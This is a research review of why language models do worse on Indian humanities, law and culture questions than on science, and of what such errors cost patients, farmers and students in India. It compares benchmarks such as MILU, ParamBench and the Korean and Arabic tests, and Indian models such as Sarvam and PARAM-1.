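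Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking models to pick out names from matching passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B found 96% of Western place names but only 81% of Arab ones. In English, it found nearly 100% of the Western names and 99% of the Arab ones, so the gap in Arabic came mostly from the language.

The rarity of names wasn't the main cause either. Models did best on names that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web corpus, and were less accurate on those that appeared more than a million times. Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube*, for instance, is both a dish and an adjective meaning "flipped". Hindi has similar cases, such as the name Asha, which also means "hope".

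This task tests reading rather than memory, because the passage contains the answer. The results don't contradict the studies of rare facts, but they show that a model can do badly on local names that are common in its training text.

### Other explanations and what they predict

Four other explanations could produce lower scores in Indian humanities and law. The table shows where each predicts a gap between humanities and science.

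| Explanation | In the base model? | In a larger model trained on the same text? | In exams from countries with plenty of text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little text about India | Yes | Yes, but smaller | No |
| Science facts recur in every language | Yes | Yes, but smaller | Yes, but smaller |
| Post-training favours science | No, or smaller | Yes | Yes |
| Small models don't retain rare facts | Yes | Little or none | No |
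| Humanities questions are harder for models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An explanation closely related to missing data is that science facts recur in every language. The laws of motion appear in textbooks from many countries, while the history of a Tamil dynasty appears mainly in Indian sources. A model may also use what it learns about physics in one language to answer questions in another. A corpus could therefore contain plenty of Indian text and still mention each historical fact far less often than each law of physics. Adding Indian text would then raise history scores, but they might always stay below physics scores.

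Science questions can also require local knowledge. If models score low because their training data lacks text about India, questions about Indian crops or one state's geology should be as hard as equally obscure questions about Indian history, while world history and foreign philosophy should be easier. Qwen3-235B's high score in intellectual property law on BhashaBench V1 fits this pattern.

Humanities questions don't seem to be harder for models in general. GPT-4 scored higher in humanities than in science on both the Korean test (64% vs. 60%, counting social science as humanities) and the Arabic test (73% vs. 70%). The Arabic humanities questions include Islamic studies, and religion is also one of the stronger subjects on the Indian tests.

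*Global MMLU* could provide another check, because most of the questions its annotators marked as cultural are about the West. English training text covers Western culture heavily, so if missing text causes the low scores, models should do about as well on these questions as on equally difficult questions without cultural content. If they do clearly worse, that would suggest that models struggle with cultural questions even when they have plenty of relevant text.

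### Does post-training favour science?

Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers that a program can check. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes this method as especially effective for mathematics, coding and symbolic reasoning, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) notes that it is hard to apply to open-ended tasks. This training could raise science scores without changing what a model knows about India. But developers could also reward correct answers to multiple-choice history questions, so the effect depends on which questions they include.

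Older results don't show that post-training consistently favours science. The chat version of Jais 30B scored 17 points higher than the base version in science and 15 points higher in humanities. For Jais 13B, the gains were 20 and 26 points. On the Korean test, the chat version of Llama-2-70B scored 5 points lower than the base version in science and 9 points lower in humanities and social science. Son and colleagues suspect that developers filter post-training data more strictly and may remove nearly all the Korean.

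These chat models date from 2023 and early 2024, before training on checkable answers became common, so we can infer little about current models from them. On MILU, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored about 20 points higher than what appears to be its base version. Comparing the two versions' scores by subject would show whether science improved most.

Post-training may also affect how well a model uses written reasoning. On a harder subset of the Korean questions, answering step by step raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 29% to 31% in science and from 28% to 35% in applied science, but lowered it from 33% to 20% in humanities and social science. Writing out the steps helps with a calculation, but it can't supply a date the model can't recall, and it may lead the model to change a correct first guess.

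HyperCLOVA X scored higher in every subject group when it reasoned in writing, rising from 21% to 30% in humanities and social science, for example. Part of that gain arises because Son and colleagues, like OpenAI with IndQA, chose questions partly on the basis that models had answered them wrong. The models Son and colleagues used for this included HyperCLOVA X itself, answering without written reasoning.

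### Larger models keep more rare facts

The Korean results include larger and smaller models from the same families. Models in a family are usually trained on mostly the same text, so a difference in their scores is more likely to come from size than from missing data. The table compares two families of base models.

| Model | Science (%) | Humanities and social science (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
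| Llama-2-13B | 33.8 | 26.3 | −7.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 41.2 | 41.2 | 0.0 |
| Yi-6B | 35.5 | 33.5 | −2.0 |
| Yi-34B | 44.3 | 47.0 | +2.7 |

In both families, the smaller model did worse in humanities and the larger one didn't, so models trained on the same corpus can differ in whether they have this gap. On the Arabic test, the larger base version of AceGPT, an Arabic adaptation of Llama 2, also improved on the smaller one more in humanities (12 points) than in science (7).

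*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examined this effect in models from many developers. The test has 1,400 questions about facts at seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. A model can't work out these facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them to answer correctly. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

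Newer models were not measurably better at these questions than older models of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. If skills improve with each generation but storing rare facts takes as much of a model's capacity as before, small models should improve faster at physics problems than at local history.

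Whether a model retains a fact depends on both the model's size and how often the fact appears in its training data. Li describes each model as having a frequency cutoff and retaining only the facts that appear more often than that. Larger models have lower cutoffs, so fifty documents about a village festival may be too few for a model with 7 billion parameters but enough for one with 400 billion. Whether a corpus has sufficient cultural data therefore depends partly on the model.

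Size may also explain why Llama-3.1-70B did better than Gemma-2-27B on Indian history in Indian languages. Among the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 37% in the ten Indian languages, against 50% for Gemma-2-9B, and its accuracy fell further from its English level. If the larger Llama did better because Meta used more Indian text than Google, the smaller Llama should have benefited too. These averages make that explanation less likely, but only the small models' scores by subject could settle the question.

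Gemma 2's size can't explain all of its errors on MILU, however. Gemma-4-31B is only slightly larger than Gemma-2-27B but scored 88%, compared with about 60% for the older model. The two tests used different procedures and slightly different questions, but the newer model's score still shows that a model of about this size can answer most of MILU. Google may have added Indian text to the training data, improved the model's command of Indian languages or trained it on more exam questions.

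### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the missing-data explanation directly on Indian exam questions with a model whose corpus they can search, such as OLMo. For each recall question, they would count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. They could then fit an equation for the chance *p* of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log(1 + documents) + *c* × human score + *d* × humanities

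Here "human score" is the share of exam candidates who answered correctly, and "humanities" is 1 for a question about arts, society or law and 0 for one about science. *d* measures how much worse the model does on humanities questions than on science questions that are equally common in the corpus and equally easy for people.

If missing data causes the gap, *d* should be clearly negative without the document count in the equation and close to zero with it. If *d* stays negative, something else lowers the humanities scores. Repeating the test with a base model, its post-trained version and a larger model trained on the same text would show whether post-training or size changes the result.

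The Korean test has human results for about 90% of its exams, but MILU has none, so researchers would first have to collect them. OLMo's corpus is mostly English, so MILU's 13,536 English questions are the natural place to start. A model trained mainly on Hindi or Tamil text would need a separate test with a corpus in those languages.

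## Does training on more Indian text raise the scores?

Extra Hindi text can greatly raise a model's scores in Hindi, but there is much less evidence that it teaches models more about India. Most published comparisons are also between models that differ in several ways, such as size and post-training, so we can't tell from them whether a lack of Indian text caused the low scores.

Training on more Indian text could improve a model's command of Indian languages or teach it new facts about India. A better command of Hindi should raise Hindi scores on any topic, including American history, while new facts should help most with questions about India.

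### Early adaptations of Llama 2

Most of the single-language models in the MILU study began as Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that Meta trained mostly on English. Developers continued its pretraining on text in an Indian language, and many then trained it to follow instructions. Verma and colleagues compared 13 of these models with the original, varying the number of solved examples in the prompt. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.6 points for a Marathi model to a gain of 3.2 points for a Hindi one. With five examples, ten models did better than the original and three did worse.

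The developers started from Llama 2, whose chat version scored about 25% in every language, no better than chance. This figure comes from subtracting the gains from the adapted models' scores. The two largest gains, both in Hindi, exceed the margin of error of about one point, so those models did improve, but they still scored below 29%. At least one result is probably wrong, because a Kannada model and a Telugu model have identical figures in all three set-ups.

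Verma and colleagues suggest that the developers used too little text, that their instruction data lacked variety, and that many of them trained only a small number of parameters. A common method of this last kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a large grid of parameters *W* unchanged and learns two thin grids, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* and *B* are each 16 numbers wide, they contain about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. Training only *A* and *B* takes far fewer computing resources, but it may leave less room for new facts.

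The researchers didn't test these reasons separately. They support the point about variety by citing Airavata, a Hindi model with more diverse instruction data, which gained 3.1 points. The starting model may also matter, since the two highest-scoring adapted models, at 40% and 32%, were built from Gemma and Llama 3 rather than Llama 2.

NVIDIA got a better result from continued pretraining with Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi, a small model that it trained further on Hindi and English text. The table compares the model's MILU scores, in per cent, with those of two general models.

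| Model | English | Hindi | Marathi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B | 51.4 | 51.4 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.3 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.9 | 32.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

All three models scored about 51% on the English questions, which also come from Indian exams. The NVIDIA model led by at least 17 points in Hindi. It also led in Marathi, which shares a script and much vocabulary with Hindi, but not in Bengali.

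We would expect this if the extra text mainly taught the model Hindi. If it had taught many new facts about India, the English score should have risen too, unless the model couldn't use in English what it had learned in Hindi. The comparison is imperfect because the NVIDIA model is somewhat larger than the other two and MILU has no score for it from before the Hindi training.

### Sarvam-M and the model it came from

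ParamBench, the test of 21 subjects in Hindi, reports scores for Mistral Small 3.1, a general model with 24 billion parameters, and for Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI made by adapting the Mistral model for Indian languages. The table shows both models' scores in eight subjects, in per cent.

| Subject | Mistral Small 3.1 | Sarvam-M | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 52.1 | 45.8 | −6.3 |
| Comparative Religion | 65.5 | 60.5 | −5.0 |
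| Philosophy | 49.9 | 45.0 | −4.9 |
| Indian Culture | 47.2 | 43.4 | −3.8 |
| Law | 44.0 | 41.9 | −2.1 |
| Current Affairs | 88.5 | 88.2 | −0.3 |
| Sociology | 54.1 | 55.0 | +0.9 |
| Rabindra Sangeet | 31.6 | 34.6 | +3.0 |

Sarvam-M scored lower in 16 of the 21 subjects, and its scores fell by an average of 1.7 points across all 21. If each subject's score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. The drop in law could easily be due to chance, but the drop in history is probably too large for that.

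Sarvam AI changed the model's post-training, not its pretraining, so these results don't show that more Indian text lowers scores. According to *Sarvam-M*, the company selected 3.7 million English prompts, translated about a third of them into ten Indian languages, and used other AI models to write the answers. It rewrote the answers to about 5% of the prompts to make them more relevant to India. It then rewarded the model for success in mathematics, programming, translation and following instructions. Little of this training would have taught the model new facts about Indian history, and it may have made the model forget some.

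The effect of post-training also varied by question format. Sarvam-M scored 7 points higher than Mistral at judging a statement and a proposed reason for it, but 8 points lower at finding an incorrect statement and 2 points lower on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Differences in how much each subject's score changed may therefore come partly from its mix of question formats.

The test set-up may have put Sarvam-M at a disadvantage. The model has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this mode is on by default according to *sarvamai / sarvam-m*, NVIDIA's guide to running the model. Maheshwari and colleagues told every model to reply with only one letter. They turned thinking off for a Qwen model but don't say what they did for Sarvam-M. If thinking was off, Sarvam-M couldn't use the reasoning it had been trained to do. If it was on, long reasoning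 could have caused some answers to be cut off, though this can't have happened often in current affairs, where Sarvam-M scored 88%.

Sarvam AI's own tests with thinking turned on gave a very different result. The next table shows some of the scores in per cent. The company itself translated every test except MILU into Indian languages.

| Test | Mistral Small | Sarvam-M | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
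| MILU, English | 78 | 83 | +5 |
| MILU, Indian languages | 59 | 75 | +16 |
| MMLU, English | 88 | 87 | −1 |
| MMLU, Indian languages | 64 | 79 | +15 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia), English | 92 | 91 | −1 |
| TriviaQA, Indian languages | 78 | 83 | +5 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics), Indian languages | 82 | 92 | +10 |
| GSM-8K, Indian languages in Latin letters | 44 | 82 | +38 |

Sarvam-M's score in Indian languages rose almost as much on MMLU, which has very little to do with India, as on MILU. The gain on trivia, which depends mostly on memory, was much smaller. The largest gain was on mathematics problems written in Latin letters, where the original model had struggled to understand the questions. Sarvam-M seems to have become better at reading Indian languages and reasoning in writing, without necessarily learning much more about India.

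Sarvam AI also tried to make the model more efficient by adding tokens for Indian words to Mistral's tokenizer. The model's knowledge dropped significantly, and extensive training on instructions didn't restore it. This is probably because a new token has no learned connections to facts, so the model must relearn those connections. The company concluded that developers need to pretrain a model from scratch to get an efficient tokenizer.

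### Small models trained from scratch

BharatGen, a government-funded project, took this approach with PARAM-1, a model with 2.9 billion parameters. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases of pretraining on a total of 7.5 trillion tokens, of which about 2.8 trillion (37%) were Hindi and the rest English. The first phase alone used about 60 times as much Hindi as AI4Bharat collected from original sources for Sangraha, its open corpus. Other material came from scanned books and translations, and the developers may also have repeated some text.

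After the first phase, the model sometimes had trouble recalling facts, so the developers added encyclopedias, textbooks, technical manuals and matching sentences in English and Hindi for the second phase. They write that this improved its recall, but they give no MILU or SANSKRITI scores from before and after, which would have been unusually direct evidence about the effect of adding factual text.

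The table compares the finished base model with other small models, in per cent correct. SANSKRITI, the test of Indian culture, is in English.

| Model | MILU, Hindi | MILU, English | SANSKRITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM-1 (2.9 billion parameters) | 30.2 | 36.3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | 33.6 | 49.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 29.2 | 44.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 29.4 | 37.6 | 55.5 |
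| Granite-3.1 (2 billion) | 26.1 | 36.1 | 61.0 |
| Sarvam-1 (2 billion) | 28.5 | 32.1 | 52.6 |

PARAM-1 and Sarvam-1, the two models built for India, have no clear advantage. In Hindi, all six models score close to chance. In English, Gemma-2 scored much higher than PARAM-1 on both tests, although Google trained it on only 2 trillion tokens, mostly English.

PARAM-1 did write better Hindi than the other models. Pundalik and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the models' grammar, meaning and relevance, using a method whose scores normally run from 1 to 5. PARAM-1 scored 3.9 in Hindi, ahead of Sarvam-1 (3.1), Gemma-2 (2.4) and Llama-3.2 (2.2). The extra Hindi text evidently helped PARAM-1's writing, but it didn't make the model more knowledgeable about India than Gemma-2.

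Some of PARAM-1's other results are unreliable. Its scores on a Hindi test of common sense match its English scores to the decimal place, probably because of a copying error. The paper's text gives MILU scores of 48.3% in Hindi and 49.7% in English, which are higher than those in its table. These higher scores may be from the instruction-tuned version, which BharatGen trained partly on questions made from preparation books for the civil service exam. MILU includes questions from that exam, so this training could raise the score without adding much wider knowledge of India.

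ParamBench also shows no clear advantage for the two Indian models. Across the benchmark's 21 subjects, PARAM-1 averaged 28%, Sarvam-1 32% and Llama-3.2-3B 31%. Gemma3-4B, a newer and somewhat larger general model, averaged 40%.

The subjects an Indian-language corpus covers may help explain this. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* describes a training corpus with eight times the concentration of scientific and technical text found in the Sangraha dataset, and six times as much programming and technical documentation. A model trained on such a corpus could learn a lot of science in Tamil or Hindi but very little about Indian music.

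### The newer Indian models

Sarvam AI's 2026 models are much larger. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion. The company devoted a "substantial portion" of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, but doesn't say how much. Both models are competitive on general knowledge. On MMLU, Sarvam 105B scored 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and Sarvam 30B scored 85.1%, compared with 81.2% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 model.

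Sarvam's own test of Indian languages measures the quality of a model's answers in those languages rather than its knowledge of India. It consists of 110 English prompts translated into 22 languages. Of these prompts, 50 are general conversation and the rest cover science, mathematics and programming. Google's Gemini 3 judged pairs of answers on fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

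On tests about India, however, both models scored lower than Google's Gemma-4-31B. A model can therefore write excellent Tamil or Odia and still have less knowledge of India than a foreign model.

Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* reports that new models from BharatGen, Sarvam AI and two other companies beat global rivals on Indic benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks test translation, speech or conversation, so the higher scores may not reflect more knowledge of India.

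The newest of these efforts is EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model from the Bengaluru company Soket AI. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) reports that the government's IndiaAI Mission announced the model on 3 November and that Soket released its parameters on 1 December. Soket trained it from scratch on more than 100 human and programming languages, mainly to carry out tasks such as writing and running code. The announcement doesn't give the mix of training text or a score for knowledge of India.

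EKA-1 could still provide useful evidence. Soket and the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar released Project EKA's *EKA_PretrainingIndicCorpus_v1* (2025), a 458-gigabyte collection of text in English and Indian languages that gives a source address for each document. If Soket trained EKA-1 on this collection, researchers could count how many of its documents contain a fact and check whether the model answers questions about that fact correctly, as others have done with English models.

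Foreign companies are adding Indian text too. IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* reports that Granite 4.0, a general model, was trained on nearly 100 billion tokens of it. To measure the effect of this text, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with it and one without.

### Translated and machine-written text

Original text in Indian languages is scarce, so developers now use models to produce training text in them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage of continued pretraining that combines original Indian text with translations. NVIDIA used Gemma-4-31B to translate English documents into 12 languages, with some of the text in Latin letters.

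Nemotron 3.5 Super later scored highest among the open models on the corrected MILU. The translations may have helped by teaching it to use its English knowledge in Indian languages. But the score doesn't show how much this training stage added, because the model has about four times as many parameters as Gemma-4-31B, which wrote the translations and scored almost as high.

A model can also write new documents instead of translating existing ones. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues at the Indian company Krutrim used five techniques to generate 540 billion tokens in ten languages (*BhashaKritika*, 2026). They trained models on this text and found that each technique involved trade-offs.

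The choice of source material matters for factual knowledge. If a model rewrites a scanned history of Odisha in ten ways, the new text repeats the book's facts and may make them easier to learn. If it writes about Odisha without a source, it can only repeat what it learned in training, including its mistakes. Both kinds of text may be fluent, so a fluency test wouldn't distinguish them.

To separate facts from fluency, researchers could make four copies of one base model and train each on the same number of additional tokens:

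- original Hindi text about India
- Hindi translations of general English text
- English text about India
- more of the text on which the model originally trained

They would then ask each copy about India and about other places, in both languages. If Hindi scores are low because the model lacks facts, text about India should raise scores most on questions about India. If the main problem is weak Hindi, the translations should help almost as much as the original Hindi text. The last copy would show how much extra training of any kind helps.

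### Looking facts up instead of learning them

Retrieval gives a model facts without retraining it. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, and then compares the list for the question, *q*, with the list for each passage, *p*:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

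The model reads the passages with the highest similarity before it answers.

Sarvam AI built such a system for Sarvam-M, with Wikipedia as the collection. The model decides whether to look something up and, if so, writes a search query in English, even when the question is in an Indian language. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short, difficult factual questions, the system raised the share of correct answers from 5% to 72%. OpenAI's o3 answered 49% correctly without looking anything up.

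Sarvam-M got 59% using Wikipedia when the questions were translated into ten Indian languages, 13 points lower than on the original questions. The facts and the encyclopedia were the same, so the drop must come from the language, through a poor translation of the question, a worse search query or a mistake in the answer. Retrieval reduces the need to memorise facts, but the model still needs a good command of the language.

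SimpleQA isn't about India, and the system would probably help less with obscure Indian facts. Its chance of finding and using the right answer is roughly:

chance that the collection contains it × chance that the search finds it × chance that the model uses it correctly

Suppose the system has a 90% chance of finding an answer that is in the collection, and a 90% chance of using it once found. If the collection contains 95% of the answers, the system will find and use about 77% of them. If it contains only 30%, as might happen with questions about one district's festivals, the figure falls to 24%, and even perfect search would raise it only to 27%.

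A search limited to English Wikipedia misses anything that appears only in an Odia article, a state assembly debate or a scanned book. Searching the whole web can find the first two if the pages are public, but not a book that exists only on paper or as images without readable text. A similarity search also returns the closest passages even if none contains the answer. For a question about a wedding custom in Sikkim, it might return a passage about one in Nepal, which the model might then present as Sikkimese.

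Search can also return outdated or conflicting sources, which may be why Perplexity made mistakes on India's amended contract law. A system must find the relevant pages and then work out which rule applies.

### Adding material that isn't online

New digitisation can help both training and retrieval, but retrieval needs far fewer copies of a text. A search system can find a fact from one readable page, while the studies of rare facts suggest that a model trained on that page once will probably not retain it. Developers who want a model to retain the contents of a rare book may need to repeat or rewrite the text many times.

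Some knowledge must be recorded before anyone can digitise it. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports that the organisation Karya documents languages and recipes from the Ho, Santhal and other communities for training models. For each language, Karya looks for speakers of different ages, genders and occupations, and sometimes for people who have moved between states, because these factors affect how people speak. BharatGen uses such datasets for its text, speech and image models.

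One speaker of a smaller language told Shaastra that young people were switching to Hindi and Santali because those languages were easier to use digitally. Recordings could help models serve such communities, but they would barely raise scores on the main exam benchmarks. MILU has no questions in Ho or Santali, and recorded material such as family recipes is unlikely to appear in a railway recruitment exam.

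## What do the errors cost people in India?

Exam scores don't measure what happens to people who rely on a model's wrong answers. Researchers have tested models on real questions from Indian patients and farmers and found errors that vary by language, but few have tracked what happened to the people who asked. The clearest measured effect on Indian users is that their writing became more like Americans' when they used AI suggestions. Researchers have mostly inferred, rather than measured, damage to health, harvests or legal rights.

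### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key. The others wrote unaided.

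The suggestions saved both groups time. Indians took 180 seconds per text with them and 278 without, while Americans took 161 and 232. Agarwal and colleagues still concluded that Americans benefited more, because Indians accepted more suggestions (25% against 19%) but gained less speed from each one. This is the weaker of their two main findings, since they divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, which gives a lower result for anyone who writes slowly to begin with. Indians also edited at least one suggestion in 64% of their texts and Americans in 59%, but that difference is within the margin of error, which is about 12 points with 260 texts.

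The shift in style is better supported. Software measured the average similarity in meaning between Indian and American texts on the same topic at 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards that of unaided Americans, about twice as far as Americans' writing moved towards that of unaided Indians (0.12).

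A program trained to tell Indian from American texts was right 91% of the time on texts written without suggestions and 84% on those written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Always answering "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The emails weren't about food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed the phrasing as well as the subject matter. Better grammar doesn't explain the shift, since the suggestions didn't reduce Indians' errors more than Americans'.

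GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. None of the 24 Indians writing without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 with suggestions did. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

GPT-4o did switch to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so the problem was its assumptions about the writer, not a lack of facts about India. A model with a perfect score on MILU could still make the same assumptions. The experiment was small, used one model from 2024, and didn't measure whether anyone thought the texts were worse.

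### What patients asked

Health researchers have real questions to work with, but they have mostly tested models on them afterwards. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) used 749 questions that cataract patients and their families had sent to a hospital's WhatsApp chatbot. Doctors had checked the original answers. The researchers gave 24 models the same questions, along with relevant passages from the hospital's documents, and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with the approved ones. The table shows factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 2.

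| Model | English (666 questions) | Hindi (19) | Kannada (23) | Telugu (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.62 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Mistral Large | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The three strongest models in the table did worse in every Indian language, even though they were given the hospital's information. But one wrong answer can lower a Hindi average by 0.1, and the questions differed between languages. Gumma and colleagues also kept only questions for which doctors had approved GPT-4's answer without changes, so the scores don't measure the error rate of the chatbot patients used.

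Some of the mistakes came from the way Indians write English. One person asked how long "saving" (shaving) should stop after surgery, and a model replied that the patient "should not be saved for more than 15 days". Another question used the Hindi word *karwat*, turning over in bed, and one answer was about when to start cooking again. A confident answer about the wrong activity is more dangerous than the first reply, which is too odd to mislead many people.

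Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied a larger sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity. Many were in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, including 702 of the 860 Hindi messages. The researchers asked models to sort the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to judge. The table shows the average rate, in per cent, at which four of the best models made each kind of mistake.

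| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | Too little information | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Not an emergency | Emergency | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Not an emergency | Too little information | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |

Models made more mistakes overall on messages written in Latin letters than on those in native scripts, but they less often treated an emergency as routine, which is the most dangerous mistake. Most of the extra errors came from classifying messages as too vague. If the service then asks a follow-up question, the result may be a short delay, but if it sends a standard reply, a woman who needs urgent care may not get it.

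Language seems to be the main cause. When GPT-4o first rewrote the Latin-letter messages in their native scripts, its overall score rose from 76% to 80%, slightly above its score on messages that people had typed in those scripts. Khullar and colleagues project that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one charity. In their test, the models labelled stored messages, and no patient acted on the labels.

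*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete pregnancy chatbot on 150 cases in each of three languages. In each language, 90 cases needed care the same day or immediately. The chatbot recognised 82 of these in English, 80 in Hindi and 77 in Assamese. The five-case difference between English and Assamese could be due to chance. Of the 45 cases that needed immediate care, the chatbot missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese.

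The tests also exposed a design mistake that no knowledge exam would reveal. The chatbot's emergency messages were initially only in English, so someone who described heavy bleeding in Assamese could have received a correct warning that she couldn't read. Jha and colleagues recommended translating them for the live service.

### When farmers ask by voice

Many farmers speak their questions, which must be transcribed before a model can answer them. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) used the best transcription system for each of three languages and had GPT-4o rate whether the transcripts were good enough to answer the farmer. GPT-4o rated 18% of the Hindi transcripts, 12% of the Telugu ones and 22% of the Odia ones unusable. Including those it rated poor, the totals were 37%, 27% and 50%. GPT-4o may judge some languages more strictly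 than others.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Most of these services transcribe a question, translate it into English, find an answer in a collection of farming guides and translate the answer back. In Hindi, "mushroom" could become "mosquitoes" during this process. Translation software also mistranslated some spellings of *dhaan* (paddy) as "money". A farmer could then get an irrelevant answer even from a model that was very good at answering questions about rice.

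Knowledge was less of a problem when the questions reached the models intact. Agronomists rated several models' answers to a set of English farming questions very highly and found no significant difference between them. But a correct answer can still be too vague for a farmer to act on. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) notes that models tend to tell farmers to apply fertiliser "appropriately" instead of giving an amount and a date.

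### Legal advice and exam preparation

The harm from wrong legal advice is inferred from tests. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of invented facts in chatbots for Indian consumer law, warns that bad guidance could lead people to make decisions with legal or financial consequences, but it doesn't describe anyone who suffered them. If a chatbot cites a section of the old criminal code, which has been replaced, someone without a lawyer has little reason to doubt it.

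The benchmarks come closest to measuring real use for students, because they consist of the same exams that students sit. The best open model now gets only about a tenth of MILU's questions wrong, but the models in ParamBench would have given much worse help to a candidate for the university teachers' exam in Karnatak music. Past papers come with answer keys, so the greater risk is in explanations and practice questions that students can't check. Some exams also deduct marks for wrong answers, so believing a false fact can lose a student more marks than not knowing the answer.

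These are estimates of exposure, not evidence that students' marks fell. Chatbots can also help people learn. In a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils helped by Google's LearnLM solved 66% of new mathematics problems, compared with 61% for those taught only by human tutors. But school mathematics in English is one of the easiest cases for a model, so the result may not carry over to state history in Odia.

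### Who is least able to catch a mistake

Someone who reads English can check a model's answer by repeating the question in English, where most models are more accurate, or by looking at an official website. But in 2011 only about one Indian in ten reported speaking English. Collis and colleagues found that most up-to-date, high-quality farming information was available only in English, so a farmer who speaks only Hindi may have no way to check an answer.

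Speakers of smaller languages are worse off, and benchmarks often don't measure their difficulties. MILU, for example, doesn't cover Bhojpuri, which many people in Bihar speak. The services there struggled to support the language, so farmers who spoke it had to ask in Hindi or not use the services.

A woman who asks a chatbot a question because she wants to keep it private is also unlikely to ask anyone else whether the answer was right. Vissamsetty, Bhanusree and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* that many women in India hesitate to discuss pregnancy with doctors because of stigma and increasingly turn to chatbots. Indian civil-society groups quoted in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reported that women may find it easier to ask a chatbot than a relative about sensitive subjects.

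### Why exam points don't convert into harm

A rough estimate of harm needs several numbers that an exam doesn't provide:

harmful errors = questions asked × share where a mistake could do damage × error rate on those questions × share of people who act on the mistake

Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions in each language, a wrong answer could do harm on 50 of them, and half of the people who get a wrong answer act on it. If the model gets 20% of those 50 questions wrong in English and 30% in Odia, there will be 5 harmful errors in English and 7.5 in Odia. If 90% of the Odia speakers act on a wrong answer because they can't check it, the Odia figure rises to 13.5. In this invented example, the lack of a second source adds 6 harmful errors, more than the 2.5 added by the 10-point gap in accuracy.

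The exam score may also be a poor guide to the error rate users see. MILU has many questions about history and physics, while users ask questions such as whether they can eat chapati before surgery. Other parts of the system can also add or remove errors. If transcription, translation, answering and translation back each preserve the meaning 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, only 81% of answers keep their meaning through all four steps.

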